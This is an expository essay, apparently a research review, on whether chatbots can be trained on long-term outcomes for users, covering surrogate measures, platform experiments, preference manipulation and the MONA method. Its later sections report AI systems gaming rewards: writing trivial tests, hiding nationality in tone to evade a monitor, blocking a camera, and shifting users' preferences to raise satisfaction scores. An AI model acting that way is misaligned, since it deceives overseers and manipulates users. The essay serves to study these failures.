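Suppose that retraining is worth 10 points more than staying in nursing for the 60% of nurses who would finish the course, and 10 points less for the 40% who would drop out. A simulator that uses only these percentages gives retraining an average value of 2 points, so a chatbot trained on it would recommend the course to everyone. If the simulator could predict which nurses would finish, the chatbot would recommend the course only to them, and the average gain across all nurses would rise to 6 points. The rough simulator is still useful, particularly if immediate ratings would have led to worse advice, but it achieves only a third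 of the possible gain.

Systematic errors don't cancel out, and training makes them matter more because it favours whatever the simulator rates highly, including the options it overrates. More options mean more errors to exploit, so the career that looks best out of thousands is more likely to be overrated than the television that looks best out of three.

A shopping simulator is fairly easy to check. Liang and colleagues had thirty people judge each of ten scenarios, and the AI judge agreed with the majority every time. The simulated customers' actions matched people's 95% of the time. The same check on ten-year career advice would take ten years if it started now. Researchers can use old records instead, as Liu and colleagues did with the German survey. But Duan and colleagues note that public records of people's conversations with AI assistants over several years are extremely scarce.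 Old surveys can therefore test whether a simulator predicts careers and marriages, but not whether it predicts how a chatbot's advice changes them.

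## Can early measurements stand in for outcomes years away?

A developer could observe what happens after a chatbot gives advice instead of simulating it. The developer could give one model to half its users and another to the rest, ask everyone ten years later how their lives were going, and train on the answers.

By then, the developer would have replaced both models many times. A ten-year study that ended today would be about a chatbot from 2016, six years before the release of ChatGPT. Some lessons might still apply, such as that students learn more from hints than from answers, but others would concern faults that newer models no longer had.

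It would also be hard to keep comparing the same two models for so long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026), which summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, points out that many long experiments test something that developers keep updating. People who started with a 2016 chatbot wouldn't still be using it in 2026, so the experiment would compare two series of models.

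Each life also gives only one label. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for ten years has over 3,600 conversations, and a single rating of the decade doesn't show which of them mattered. Denton and colleagues add that other influences on users' lives make it hard to attribute long-run outcomes to particular behaviour by a model. If the nurse is happier at forty, the reason could be the advice to retrain, a marriage or a better boss.

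### The size of the experiment

Suppose one model leaves people 0.1 standard deviations better off than another. If people rate their lives from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, that is a fifth of a point. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is

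n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect quadruples the number, to about 6,280.

A large chatbot company could easily find 3,140 people for the two groups, but they would provide only one comparison between two models. Collecting 700 comparisons, the number Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, would take about 2.2 million people, each followed for ten years.

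A reward model can learn from unreliable labels, so the developer could also train it on comparisons between individuals, without waiting for a significant difference between groups. These labels would be extremely noisy. If outcomes follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the person with the better model will be better off only 53% of the time. A judge who knew the right answer but responded at random 94% of the time would be equally accurate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that human judges respond at random 10% of the time.

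### What makes an early measurement good enough

Medical researchers face a similar delay, so they often measure a surrogate, an early result that predicts a later one. In a cancer trial, for example, they may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still give the wrong answer about a treatment. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Once you know someone's surrogate, learning which treatment they had must tell you nothing more about their late outcome. If S is the surrogate, W the treatment and Y the late outcome, then

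P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use the effect of smaller school classes on later earnings to illustrate how an early measurement can fail to stand in for a later outcome. Test scores are an obvious surrogate for earnings, but small classes may also improve non-cognitive skills that the tests don't fully capture. Pupils with the same scores would then have different earnings prospects depending on class size, and the scores would underestimate the benefit of small classes.

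Adding more early measurements makes the condition easier to satisfy. Athey and colleagues combine them into a surrogate index, which is the late outcome that the early measurements predict. The method has four steps:

1. Find an older dataset that records both the early measurements and the late outcome, and fit a formula that predicts one from the other.
2. Run the new experiment just long enough to collect the early measurements.
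3. Use the formula to predict the late outcome of each person in the experiment.
4. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

The result is an unbiased estimate of the long-run effect if three assumptions hold. First, the treatment is random, or as good as random after accounting for people's earlier characteristics. Second, Prentice's condition holds. Third, people with the same early measurements and background have the same distribution of late outcomes in both datasets.

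### Nine years of employment from eighteen months of data

Athey and colleagues tested their index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group, and researchers tracked their employment for nine years. Athey and colleagues set the later results aside and tried to predict them from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments. They fitted the prediction formula to data from 13,725 people at three other Californian sites.

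| Estimate of the nine-year effect | Employment rate | Earnings per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Real nine-year results | +6.4 points | +$249 |
| Surrogate index from six quarters | +6.1 points | +$239 |
| Average effect in the first six quarters | +11.7 points | +$327 |

The programme's early benefits faded, so anyone who assumed they would last would have overestimated the effect on employment by more than 80%. The index corrected nearly all of this error, but it needed more than the first quarter's data, which alone gave an estimate of only 1.1 points.

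This result is impressive, but the problem was fairly easy. The early measurements included employment, which was also the outcome, and the first six quarters counted toward the nine-year average. Without those quarters, rough arithmetic gives a predicted effect of about 5.0 points for the remaining thirty and an actual effect of 5.3, so the index still predicted well. It would be much harder to use how someone feels a month after changing careers to predict whether they will be glad they did.

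Athey and colleagues also used the nine-year data to check the assumptions. Once they accounted for the first six quarters, being in the programme made no detectable difference to later employment, as Prentice's condition requires. Comparability failed the test, because people in Riverside had somewhat different outcomes from people elsewhere with the same early records. The estimate was still accurate, but we can't count on that with another programme.

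A researcher who had only the two datasets could not have tested Prentice's condition. Without that assumption, the six quarters of data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-run results in several studies.

A library for chatbots would have a comparability problem. To predict people's careers ten years ahead, a developer needs a dataset whose early measurements are at least ten years old, from before people had chatbots to advise them. Passing a programming course in 2016 may have led to a different career from passing one now, particularly if an AI system helped with the coursework. People who pass may also be more determined than people who don't, which could help their careers whether or not they take the course. *The Surrogate Index*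 relies on measuring such differences, while *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes an alternative for when some of them are unobserved.

### A treatment that improved the surrogate

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Heart attacks often leave patients with extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why these seemed worth treating. An extra beat comes before the heart has filled, so it pumps too little blood. Extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, a potentially fatal rhythm. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

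To test this, the CAST researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, so the surrogate had already improved. They then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

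The drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats didn't capture. Among patients with equally few extra beats, those on a drug could be in more danger than those on a placebo, so Prentice's condition failed. A simple linear model separates the two routes:

effect on the outcome = (effect on the surrogate × value of the surrogate) + direct effect

An estimate based on a surrogate includes only the part of a treatment's effect that acts through the surrogate, so it misses any direct effect on the outcome. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the drugs' direct effect was harmful and outweighed any benefit from suppressing extra heartbeats.

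*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* cautions against generalising too far from the trial, which enrolled only a narrow, high-risk group of heart attack survivors. Doctors then applied the trial's findings to many other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. The same caution applies to surrogates that succeed. Six quarters of employment data worked as a surrogate for a job programme in Riverside, which is some reason to trust them for other job programmes but very little reason to trust them for a chatbot.

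### Why training makes surrogates less reliable

The doctors in CAST chose their drugs for a medical reason and tested them once. Training tests a surrogate much more harshly, because it searches many kinds of behaviour for whatever raises the score.

Suppose each extra practice problem a student finishes this week adds one point to their score on an exam next year, because students usually have to work the problems out. A developer then rewards a chatbot for the number of problems its users finish.

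| Chatbot's behaviour | Extra problems finished | Direct effect on the exam | Total effect on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the method | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Supplies the answers | 20 | −25 | −5 |

With these invented numbers, training could select the worse behaviour because supplying answers raises the surrogate four times as much as explaining the method does. This problem didn't show up in the older data because few of those students had a chatbot that would do their homework. If the developer refitted the formula to the new data, it might find that finished problems no longer predicted exam scores.

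Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop in which one participant gave a similar example. A platform might find that use of its service after 7 days predicts use after 60 days, then send users a notification every 7 days. This would raise 7-day use without giving anyone a better reason to stay.

There is some evidence that optimising a well-chosen surrogate can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to develop a customer-targeting policy meant to raise revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates of the policy's effect from the index were indistinguishable from estimates based on the real 18-month revenue. A policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the status quo. However, an optimiser that chooses which customers to target has far fewer ways to raise the surrogate without improving the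 long-term outcome than one that writes every sentence a user reads.

### What platforms learned from long experiments

Companies that recommend videos, posts and products have a lot of practical experience with this problem. Early recommender systems optimised for clicks, views and likes. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms later moved towards "long-term value" after finding that these signals often didn't match users' longer-term interests.

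Sigerson and colleagues typically try to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users after six months, using a week of data on clicks, comments and return visits. They note that chatbot developers may have a similar problem when adjusting a model or its instructions. Large platforms run over 10,000 experiments a year, most of which are far too short to measure long-run effects directly.

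Workshop participants generally agreed that short-run effects rarely change sign. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same metric.

This counts against the idea that short-term feedback usually points in the wrong direction. But two months is short, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence about long-run effects is scarce. Platforms tend to end experiments early when the effects are very large, so the ones that continue aren't typical. Short experiments can also miss people who don't use the service during the test, and the effects on them may be different.

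The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including the quality of content. Sigerson and colleagues report several from earlier publications and company documents:

- Facebook removed some of the quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users, including one that penalised clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
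- Facebook also showed some users only the most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the service at first and more after a year.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered "trashy". Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.
- Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often.

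In each case, measuring for longer favoured the version that seems better for users. A developer who judged Bing's experiment by the number of searches in the first few days might have mistaken worse results for an improvement. This is good reason to think a longer evaluation window can correct some faults of immediate feedback, even when the metric is only whether people come back.

Denton and colleagues object that platforms have mostly defined long-term value as retention or continued engagement, which are centred on the platform. Optimising for these measures often fails to address problems such as addiction and weaker human relationships, and can make them worse. Some platforms have tried to measure well-being by asking users directly, but how to optimise for it remains an open problem.

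Retention was a useful measure in the clickbait experiment because users who got worse content eventually used the service less. It is a poor surrogate for well-being when people leave for good reasons or stay for bad ones. If the nurse finishes her course, finds work she loves and no longer needs advice, she lowers the chatbot's retention, while a user who can't write a difficult message without help raises it. Waiting ten years to measure retention would avoid relying on early measurements, but it still wouldn't reliably show whether users were better off.

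Platforms also struggle to learn which early signals to trust. People with a lot of free time tend to use a service more both this month and next year, so a correlation between early and later use doesn't show that raising one would raise the other. In a 21-month experiment on the number of adverts at Pandora, a music service, methods based on such correlations were often biased and sometimes got the sign of the effect wrong.

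Sigerson and colleagues prefer surrogates learned from past experiments, but learning an index with ten components this way requires at least ten long experiments. If one group in an experiment happens to contain unusually active people, both the early and late results will look good, so the early result will seem to predict the late one even when the treatment did nothing. Taking the early result from half of each experiment's users and the late result from the other half can remove this error.

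### Proposals for language models

Researchers have proposed several ways to bring longer-run evidence into chatbot development. One is to question panels of users repeatedly over months or years. The month-long trials of warm and sycophantic chatbots show that this can measure effects that a single rating would miss. But Denton and colleagues note that panels and diary studies are hard to scale, and that their results usually arrive after the model is finished and rarely influence the next one's training.

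Follow-up prompts tied to later events would be cheaper. The browser extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues asks users to reconsider a conversation when a related email arrives. It can also ask whether the conversation influenced their decision and whether they are willing to share their browsing history from the time in between. This would help a developer connect a particular answer with its result, which a yearly survey can't do. It would work best for decisions with a clear endpoint, such as booking a trip, and less well for the nurse's retraining, because no single email is likely to mark when the nurse finds out whether it was worthwhile.

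The most ambitious proposal is to turn measurements of a user's trajectory into a training signal. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In one conversation, this might be curiosity, but spread over ten weekly conversations, it could be a sign of growing risk. A system that counts the mentions but ignores the time between them would treat both cases the same.

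Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking such patterns with methods from the study of dynamic systems, which can identify when someone's condition is approaching a turning point. Developers could then turn the measurements into rewards or constraints for training. The researchers also suggest using signs of psychological change in users' messages, such as a loss of skill, as reward feedback.

None of these three papers reports training a model on long-run data. Researchers have used panels to measure the effects of chatbots. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected follow-up ratings, but their extension doesn't update the underlying model. The trajectory-based rewards are only a proposal. Training experiments have used simulated outcomes, a user's next message and immediate reactions such as hearts, none of which requires a long wait. Chatbot companies may be doing more privately.

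Training could raise a trajectory-based reward without improving the outcome it stands in for, as it can with other surrogates. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a score based on someone's writing only weakly approximates their state of mind, and that a user who doesn't mention a problem may still have it. Suppose a chatbot loses reward whenever its users' messages express more loneliness over time. It could improve its score by helping them find friends, or by changing the subject whenever they mention being lonely. Changing the subject is much easier, and no one could tell from the scores alone which it had done.

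A developer could reduce this risk by training on one measure and checking the result with another, such as a survey that is never used in the reward. If users' messages showed less loneliness but the survey did not, the developer would know that the surrogate had stopped working. Sigerson and colleagues similarly conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments.

### Surrogates for the story of a life

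Surrogates are best suited to delayed value. An index of the nurse's early grades, income and health could predict her total welfare over ten years. Narrative relations are harder to predict, because someone would first have to assess how the parts of many people's lives fitted together to provide outcomes for the index to predict.

The nurse's mood during her year of retraining would be a poor surrogate, because the year is miserable whether it leads to work she loves or to nothing. Mitchell and colleagues mention existing questionnaires about personal growth, meaning and purpose. These seem more promising, because someone who can say what a hard year is for may be more likely to find later that it was worthwhile. Recording her goal and her progress towards it would also help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adapting methods for tracing characters and relationships through novels. These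 methods might connect a conversation about retraining with one about a new job years later.

Even a good surrogate would give only a probability that the struggle will lead to success. Suppose a success is worth 3 extra points if it grows out of an earlier failure, and the nurse has a 60% chance of such a success. The index would add 1.8 points, but she will eventually get either 3 or none, so its estimate will be wrong for her. Like a rough simulator, the index could still be useful for training if its estimates were right on average.

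Prentice's condition is a more serious obstacle. Imagine two nurses who end up in the same job with the same skills, income and mood. One thought hard about what she wanted and worked out her own plan, while the other followed a plan that a chatbot gave her. If a life is better when its success comes from the person's own efforts and choices, then the chatbot's behaviour affects the outcome directly, in a way that measuring skills, income and mood would miss. The surrogate would also have to include how each nurse made her decision and how much of the work was hers.

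If Hersch and Weltman are right that later events can't change what the hard year was worth at the time, a developer with a detailed enough record of this kind could assess that year without waiting. On Velleman's or Dorsey's view, the record would still support only a forecast.

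## Should an AI system be trained on how a person's life goes?

Even if a developer could reliably measure how users' lives went over ten years, it wouldn't follow that the developer should train a chatbot to raise that measure. Two position papers from 2026 argue for moving toward this kind of training, but there are serious objections.

### The case for longer supervision

Denton and colleagues call the current approach "alignment myopia" because it focuses too narrowly on people's immediate preferences. They divide well-being into cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency, and argue that in each area the same use of AI can help now and do harm later. For example, people can explore who they are with a chatbot without fear of judgement, but someone who keeps asking it for guidance instead of reflecting may gradually stop trusting their own intuition.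 A rating given right after a conversation can easily reflect how comfortable it was, but not a loss of self-trust that develops later.

They want developers to build evidence about long-term effects into training objectives and data, without replacing immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of welfare. Developers would have to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values.

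Anderson and colleagues' proposal is more specific. Companies would offer an opt-in mode for long-term well-being alongside the usual chatbot. Users would choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. When the coach disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. Companies would ask willing users follow-up questions days or weeks later, first to evaluate the mode and then, once they had validated the answers, to train it. They would also disclose what each mode optimises for and repeat the same tests after every major update.

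The paper gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but after several weeks such answers can help the user put off looking honestly at the relationship. The easiest remedy to implement is to reward features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. The hardest is to compare whole series of conversations by whether users ended up with less regret or greater clarity.

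Between these is a value model, which reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how things will turn out. The chatbot gets credit for a reply that raises the prediction. If Φ is the prediction, the extra reward for each step is

γΦ(situation after the step) − Φ(situation before it)

With γ = 1 and Φ set to 0 at the end, these extras add up to minus the starting prediction, which no reply can change. The best behaviour is therefore the same with or without them, but the chatbot learns it faster with them. The extras help show which replies deserve credit, but as Anderson and colleagues point out, someone still has to decide which outcome to aim for.

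One argument for training on outcomes is that people trust good mentors and therapists partly because they will say unwelcome things. This is a good argument against training a chatbot only to please, but a weaker one for training on outcomes. Mentors mostly use their judgement about what will help. They don't learn what to say by trying things on thousands of people and repeating whatever produces the highest life satisfaction ten years later. A developer could ask the people who rate replies to use the same kind of judgement.

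### A reason to change the person

A system that earns reward when people are satisfied can raise its score by helping them get what they want or by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by adding a person's cognitive state, written θ, to the usual model of reinforcement learning. This state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times.

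In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about health instead of supporting her diet. Suppose, for illustration, that the diet gives her 5 points of satisfaction a day and fast food without guilt would give her 8, but talking her out of her worries would first lower her satisfaction by a total of 60 points. The extra 3 points a day would make up for that loss after 20 days, so optimising over a week favours supporting the diet, while optimising over a year favours changing her mind.

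Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person's preferences can change but not change back. If the new preferences would produce a higher average reward in the long run, a system that maximises satisfaction as the person feels it at the time will always cause the change, provided its horizon is long enough.

Another example shows why we can't just ask the person which outcome was better. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, and he becomes a conspiracy theorist for as long as it keeps showing them. Bob scores each exposure at −100 beforehand, but at +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals over ten days are as follows.

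| Who scores the ten days | Conspiracy theories every day | None |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is each day | −100 + 900 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

The original Bob thinks the ten days without conspiracy theories are better, and the later Bob thinks they are worse. Each is consistent, and more ratings from either wouldn't settle the disagreement.

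The two obvious ways to supervise long-run value both favor the later Bob's opinion. Adding up yearly ratings of well-being gives the second row, and asking someone at the end of a decade how it went gives the third. The third is even more open to manipulation, because the final Bob's opinion replaces all the earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues note that under this objective the system has an incentive to influence Bob even if it looks only one step ahead.

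We can't tell from the scores alone that the original Bob is right, though it may seem obvious. Suppose that at thirty the nurse would hate the thought of office work, but at forty she would love being a programmer. Her scores could be the same as Bob's, yet many people would say that she had grown, not that someone had manipulated her. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

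Relying on the earlier self can also cause problems. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will dislike it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rates every day of it −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might choose. Each one either allows influence that seems undesirable or rules out too much. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this standard would probably often lead to inaction in real situations too.

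These are toy examples, so we can't infer from them how often a chatbot trained on long-run outcomes would steer people this way. The difficulty of long-run training might offer some protection, since a system that gets one noisy label per decade would struggle to discover a subtle method of persuasion. But better surrogates and value models would remove this protection, because they are meant to help a system learn what raises the final score. Lowering someone's expectations may be an easier way to raise that score than improving their life.

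### Far-sighted approval with a short horizon

Shortening the optimisation horizon removes some of these incentives. Alice's assistant can't gain from a year of guilt-free fast food if training counts only today. But a short horizon can also hide the downsides of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that optimises only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it.

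Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the short horizon and getting the foresight from a judge. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each situation s, the system learns to choose the action a that maximises

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where approval is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards for later steps never enter the calculation. The chatbot could still learn to recommend a two-year course, because a judge can see why a course might help. However, it would gain nothing now from making the nurse easier to please in two years' time.

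The researchers tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write very simple tests, some with the same correct output every time, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA got exactly the same feedback on each step, but it earned less measured reward and did better on separate, high-quality tests.

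In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve each loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an identical Welsh applicant's. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as was possible without that information.

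The remaining setting was a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score with both. Longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. When the researchers added errors to the judge's foresight, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which it performed well without cheating.

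The loan experiment is better evidence for the short horizon than for far-sighted approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. The judge's signal therefore seems to have had little influence in that run. Both language-model settings also had only two steps, so applying these results to a decade of advice would be a large extrapolation.

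### Why MONA conflicts with learning from outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. A frozen model made a loan decision from each rewritten application, and the rewriting model's approval depended on how good that decision was. Nationality began to influence the decisions again, although the horizon was still one step. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the judge, not on its observed results.

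This rules out much of what advocates of longer supervision want. A value model trained on users' later regret would bring outcomes back into the approval score, as would simulated hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues discuss Liang and colleagues' method as an example of the latter, but they would rather use foresight and deal with flattery by other means, such as giving judges better tools for spotting it.

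The two methods address different faults. Simulated hindsight can expose a false claim about a product. MONA can't do this, because a chatbot still earns approval for a single flattering or exaggerated reply that fools its current judge. But MONA does remove the reward for manoeuvres spread over several steps, such as lowering someone's ambitions this year to get better ratings later.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the judge doesn't recognise. The paper's example is a 2016 move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that baffled top players and later turned out to be brilliant. Likewise, if an unusual career path would suit the nurse but no judge could see why, a chatbot trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn to recommend it. Farquhar and colleagues introduce the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't advise using it on current systems, where they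 think the risks are still limited and developers should improve their monitoring first.

Judges can go beyond a quick opinion by asking a research team or setting up a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. If long studies show that career changers benefit from trying the new job for a week first, a judge can approve that suggestion without knowing what happened to this nurse. But if developers kept revising the judges' guidance to match what the latest chatbot's users reported, they would gradually recreate training on outcomes, with the judges as an intermediate step.

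### Whose idea of a good life?

A chatbot that favours someone's long-term good over what they ask for has to rely on a view of what is good for them. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. Psychologists disagree about these standards too. Anderson and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires, including one that measures life satisfaction and one that measures several dimensions of flourishing. Training needs a single ranking, so someone has to decide how to rank outcomes when the two questionnaires give conflicting results.

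Training the chatbot would require choosing between Velleman's view and the additive view, and leaving that choice to the code wouldn't make it neutral. A plain sum of yearly ratings assumes the additive view, while a bonus for improvement may lead the chatbot to recommend a harder start to people who don't believe that an upward slope makes a life better.

Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode themselves, could see what it was for and could leave at any time. They also want the ordinary chatbot to remain available, which answers those who think most people just want a tool that does what they ask. Letting users choose the mode removes much of the objection, since asking a coach to challenge you differs from having one forced on you. They concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings and labels can still steer people.

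A right to overrule the chatbot favors a person's later self over her earlier one, though. If Alice has told the assistant to refuse her requests for fast food and then asks for some, an override lets the new request prevail, and without one her earlier instruction stands. People differ on which is better, and the same person may want a binding commitment about gambling but not about dessert. A developer could ask Alice in advance which instructions she wants to be able to reverse, but she might change her mind about that as well.

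Asking what someone would want if they knew more doesn't always help either. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept this approach when people are only learning facts about the world or about what they enjoy. But if someone comes to value a different way of life, the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. Adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves requires deciding how much weight to give each, and it treats the person as a collection of moments. Velleman made a similar objection to adding up welfare.

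Instead, Tan and colleagues want developers to align an AI system with standards suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects. For a personal assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. That makes some decisions easier, since people who disagree about the good life may still agree that an assistant shouldn't deceive its user or encourage dependence. But it doesn't settle whether a good assistant should encourage the nurse to retrain.

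### The cost of recording lives

To train an AI system on how people's lives go, a developer needs information about those lives. Critics worry that this would give companies a reason to collect intrusive data or put users under surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that participation should be voluntary, that developers should collect as little data as possible, and that measurements should protect privacy by design. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives in the long run without anyone auditing the effects.

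Developers already record whether people return to an app, but recording someone's life is a larger intrusion. How much larger depends on the kind of value a developer wants to measure. Measuring delayed value might require only a few numbers a year, but measuring narrative relations requires the kind of information people normally put in a diary. That information would be especially useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

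The record would also include people who hadn't agreed to it. If the nurse describes her marriage or a conflict at work, her husband and colleagues become part of the data, and she can't consent on their behalf.

Collecting as little data as possible also makes the measurements worse. People who agree to years of questions may differ from those who refuse, and a short survey captures less than a detailed record. Anderson and colleagues want the well-being mode to detect patterns such as lost sleep, increasing distress and reliance on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. To do that, it needs a memory of earlier conversations, even if it never sends them to the company.

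Training on ten-year comparisons would also take far more users than evaluating a model. A company could take much more care when asking a few thousand volunteers for detailed records than when asking millions of users.

### Four ways to use the long run

One option is to optimise long-run outcomes directly. A chatbot trained this way could discover good advice that no judge would have thought of, and its training wouldn't depend on anyone's forecast. But this approach exposes users to all the incentives in Carroll's examples, requires the most data, and commits the developer to a particular measure of a good life. This seems hard to justify while nobody can reliably distinguish a person who has grown from one whom the system has made easier to please.

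Developers could instead use outcomes only to evaluate models and to reject or withdraw those that do badly. Farquhar and colleagues give a good reason to keep a check separate from training. If a scanner catches a system sending out malicious code and the developer then trains the system against the scanner, the system may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A survey of well-being could fail in the same way if developers trained systems on it.

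This approach gives up detailed feedback on what to do better. A failed check shows that something went wrong over several months, but not which replies caused it. The check can also become a weak form of training if developers keep trying new versions until one passes. If each harmful version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty will pass. And no company will delay a release for ten years, so harms that appear late can only count against models that people have already used.

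Another approach protects people's capacity to direct their own lives without prescribing how they use it. People with very different ideas of a good life have reason to value this capacity. Denton and colleagues cite research in which people kept a sense of ownership over their work when they used AI as a partner and retained control of the main ideas. A developer could test whether users can still write a difficult message alone, and could have the chatbot ask for a user's own draft before helping.

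Kanwal and Tran describe a formal version. The system maximises its estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change them. One limit restricts conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another restricts how far the person would reject what happened when they look back on it. Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch, without experiments, and it assumes that a system can estimate someone's values from their behaviour and words. They also want limits on manipulation, because looking back is a weak test on its own: Bob the conspiracy theorist would pass it.

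Protecting people's capacity to direct their own lives gives up some benefits they may reasonably want. Someone with little time, for example, might be happy never to learn how to fill in a tax return. A person can also be fully capable of directing their life and still be lonely or poor, so protecting that capacity works better as a limit on what a chatbot does than as its whole purpose.

Finally, users could state their own long-term aims and revise them whenever they like. The nurse might say that she wants work she finds absorbing and will accept a hard year to get it. A judge could then rate a reply partly by whether it serves that aim, which is easier than deciding what would be good for her in general.

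This gives up any protection against badly chosen aims. It can also bring back the problem of easy standards, because a chatbot that earns reward whenever users report achieving their aims can improve its score by encouraging modest ones. Judging each reply against the aims the user had before the conversation would weaken this incentive, particularly with MONA's short horizon. But a user whom the chatbot had already persuaded to aim lower would bring that lower aim to the next conversation.

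A developer could combine these approaches. Judges could approve each reply based on the user's stated aims, within limits that protect the user's skills and independence, while a separate panel of volunteers reports months or years later on whether the system left them better off. The developer would learn more slowly than by training on the panel's answers, but keeping those answers out of training would preserve them as a fairly independent check.

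A dated record of the nurse's aims would also help with her own assessment. If she says at forty that she never really wanted the career she gave up, she could compare this with what she wrote at thirty. The record wouldn't establish whether she was right at thirty or at forty, but unlike a single rating at the end of the decade, it would show that she had changed her mind.
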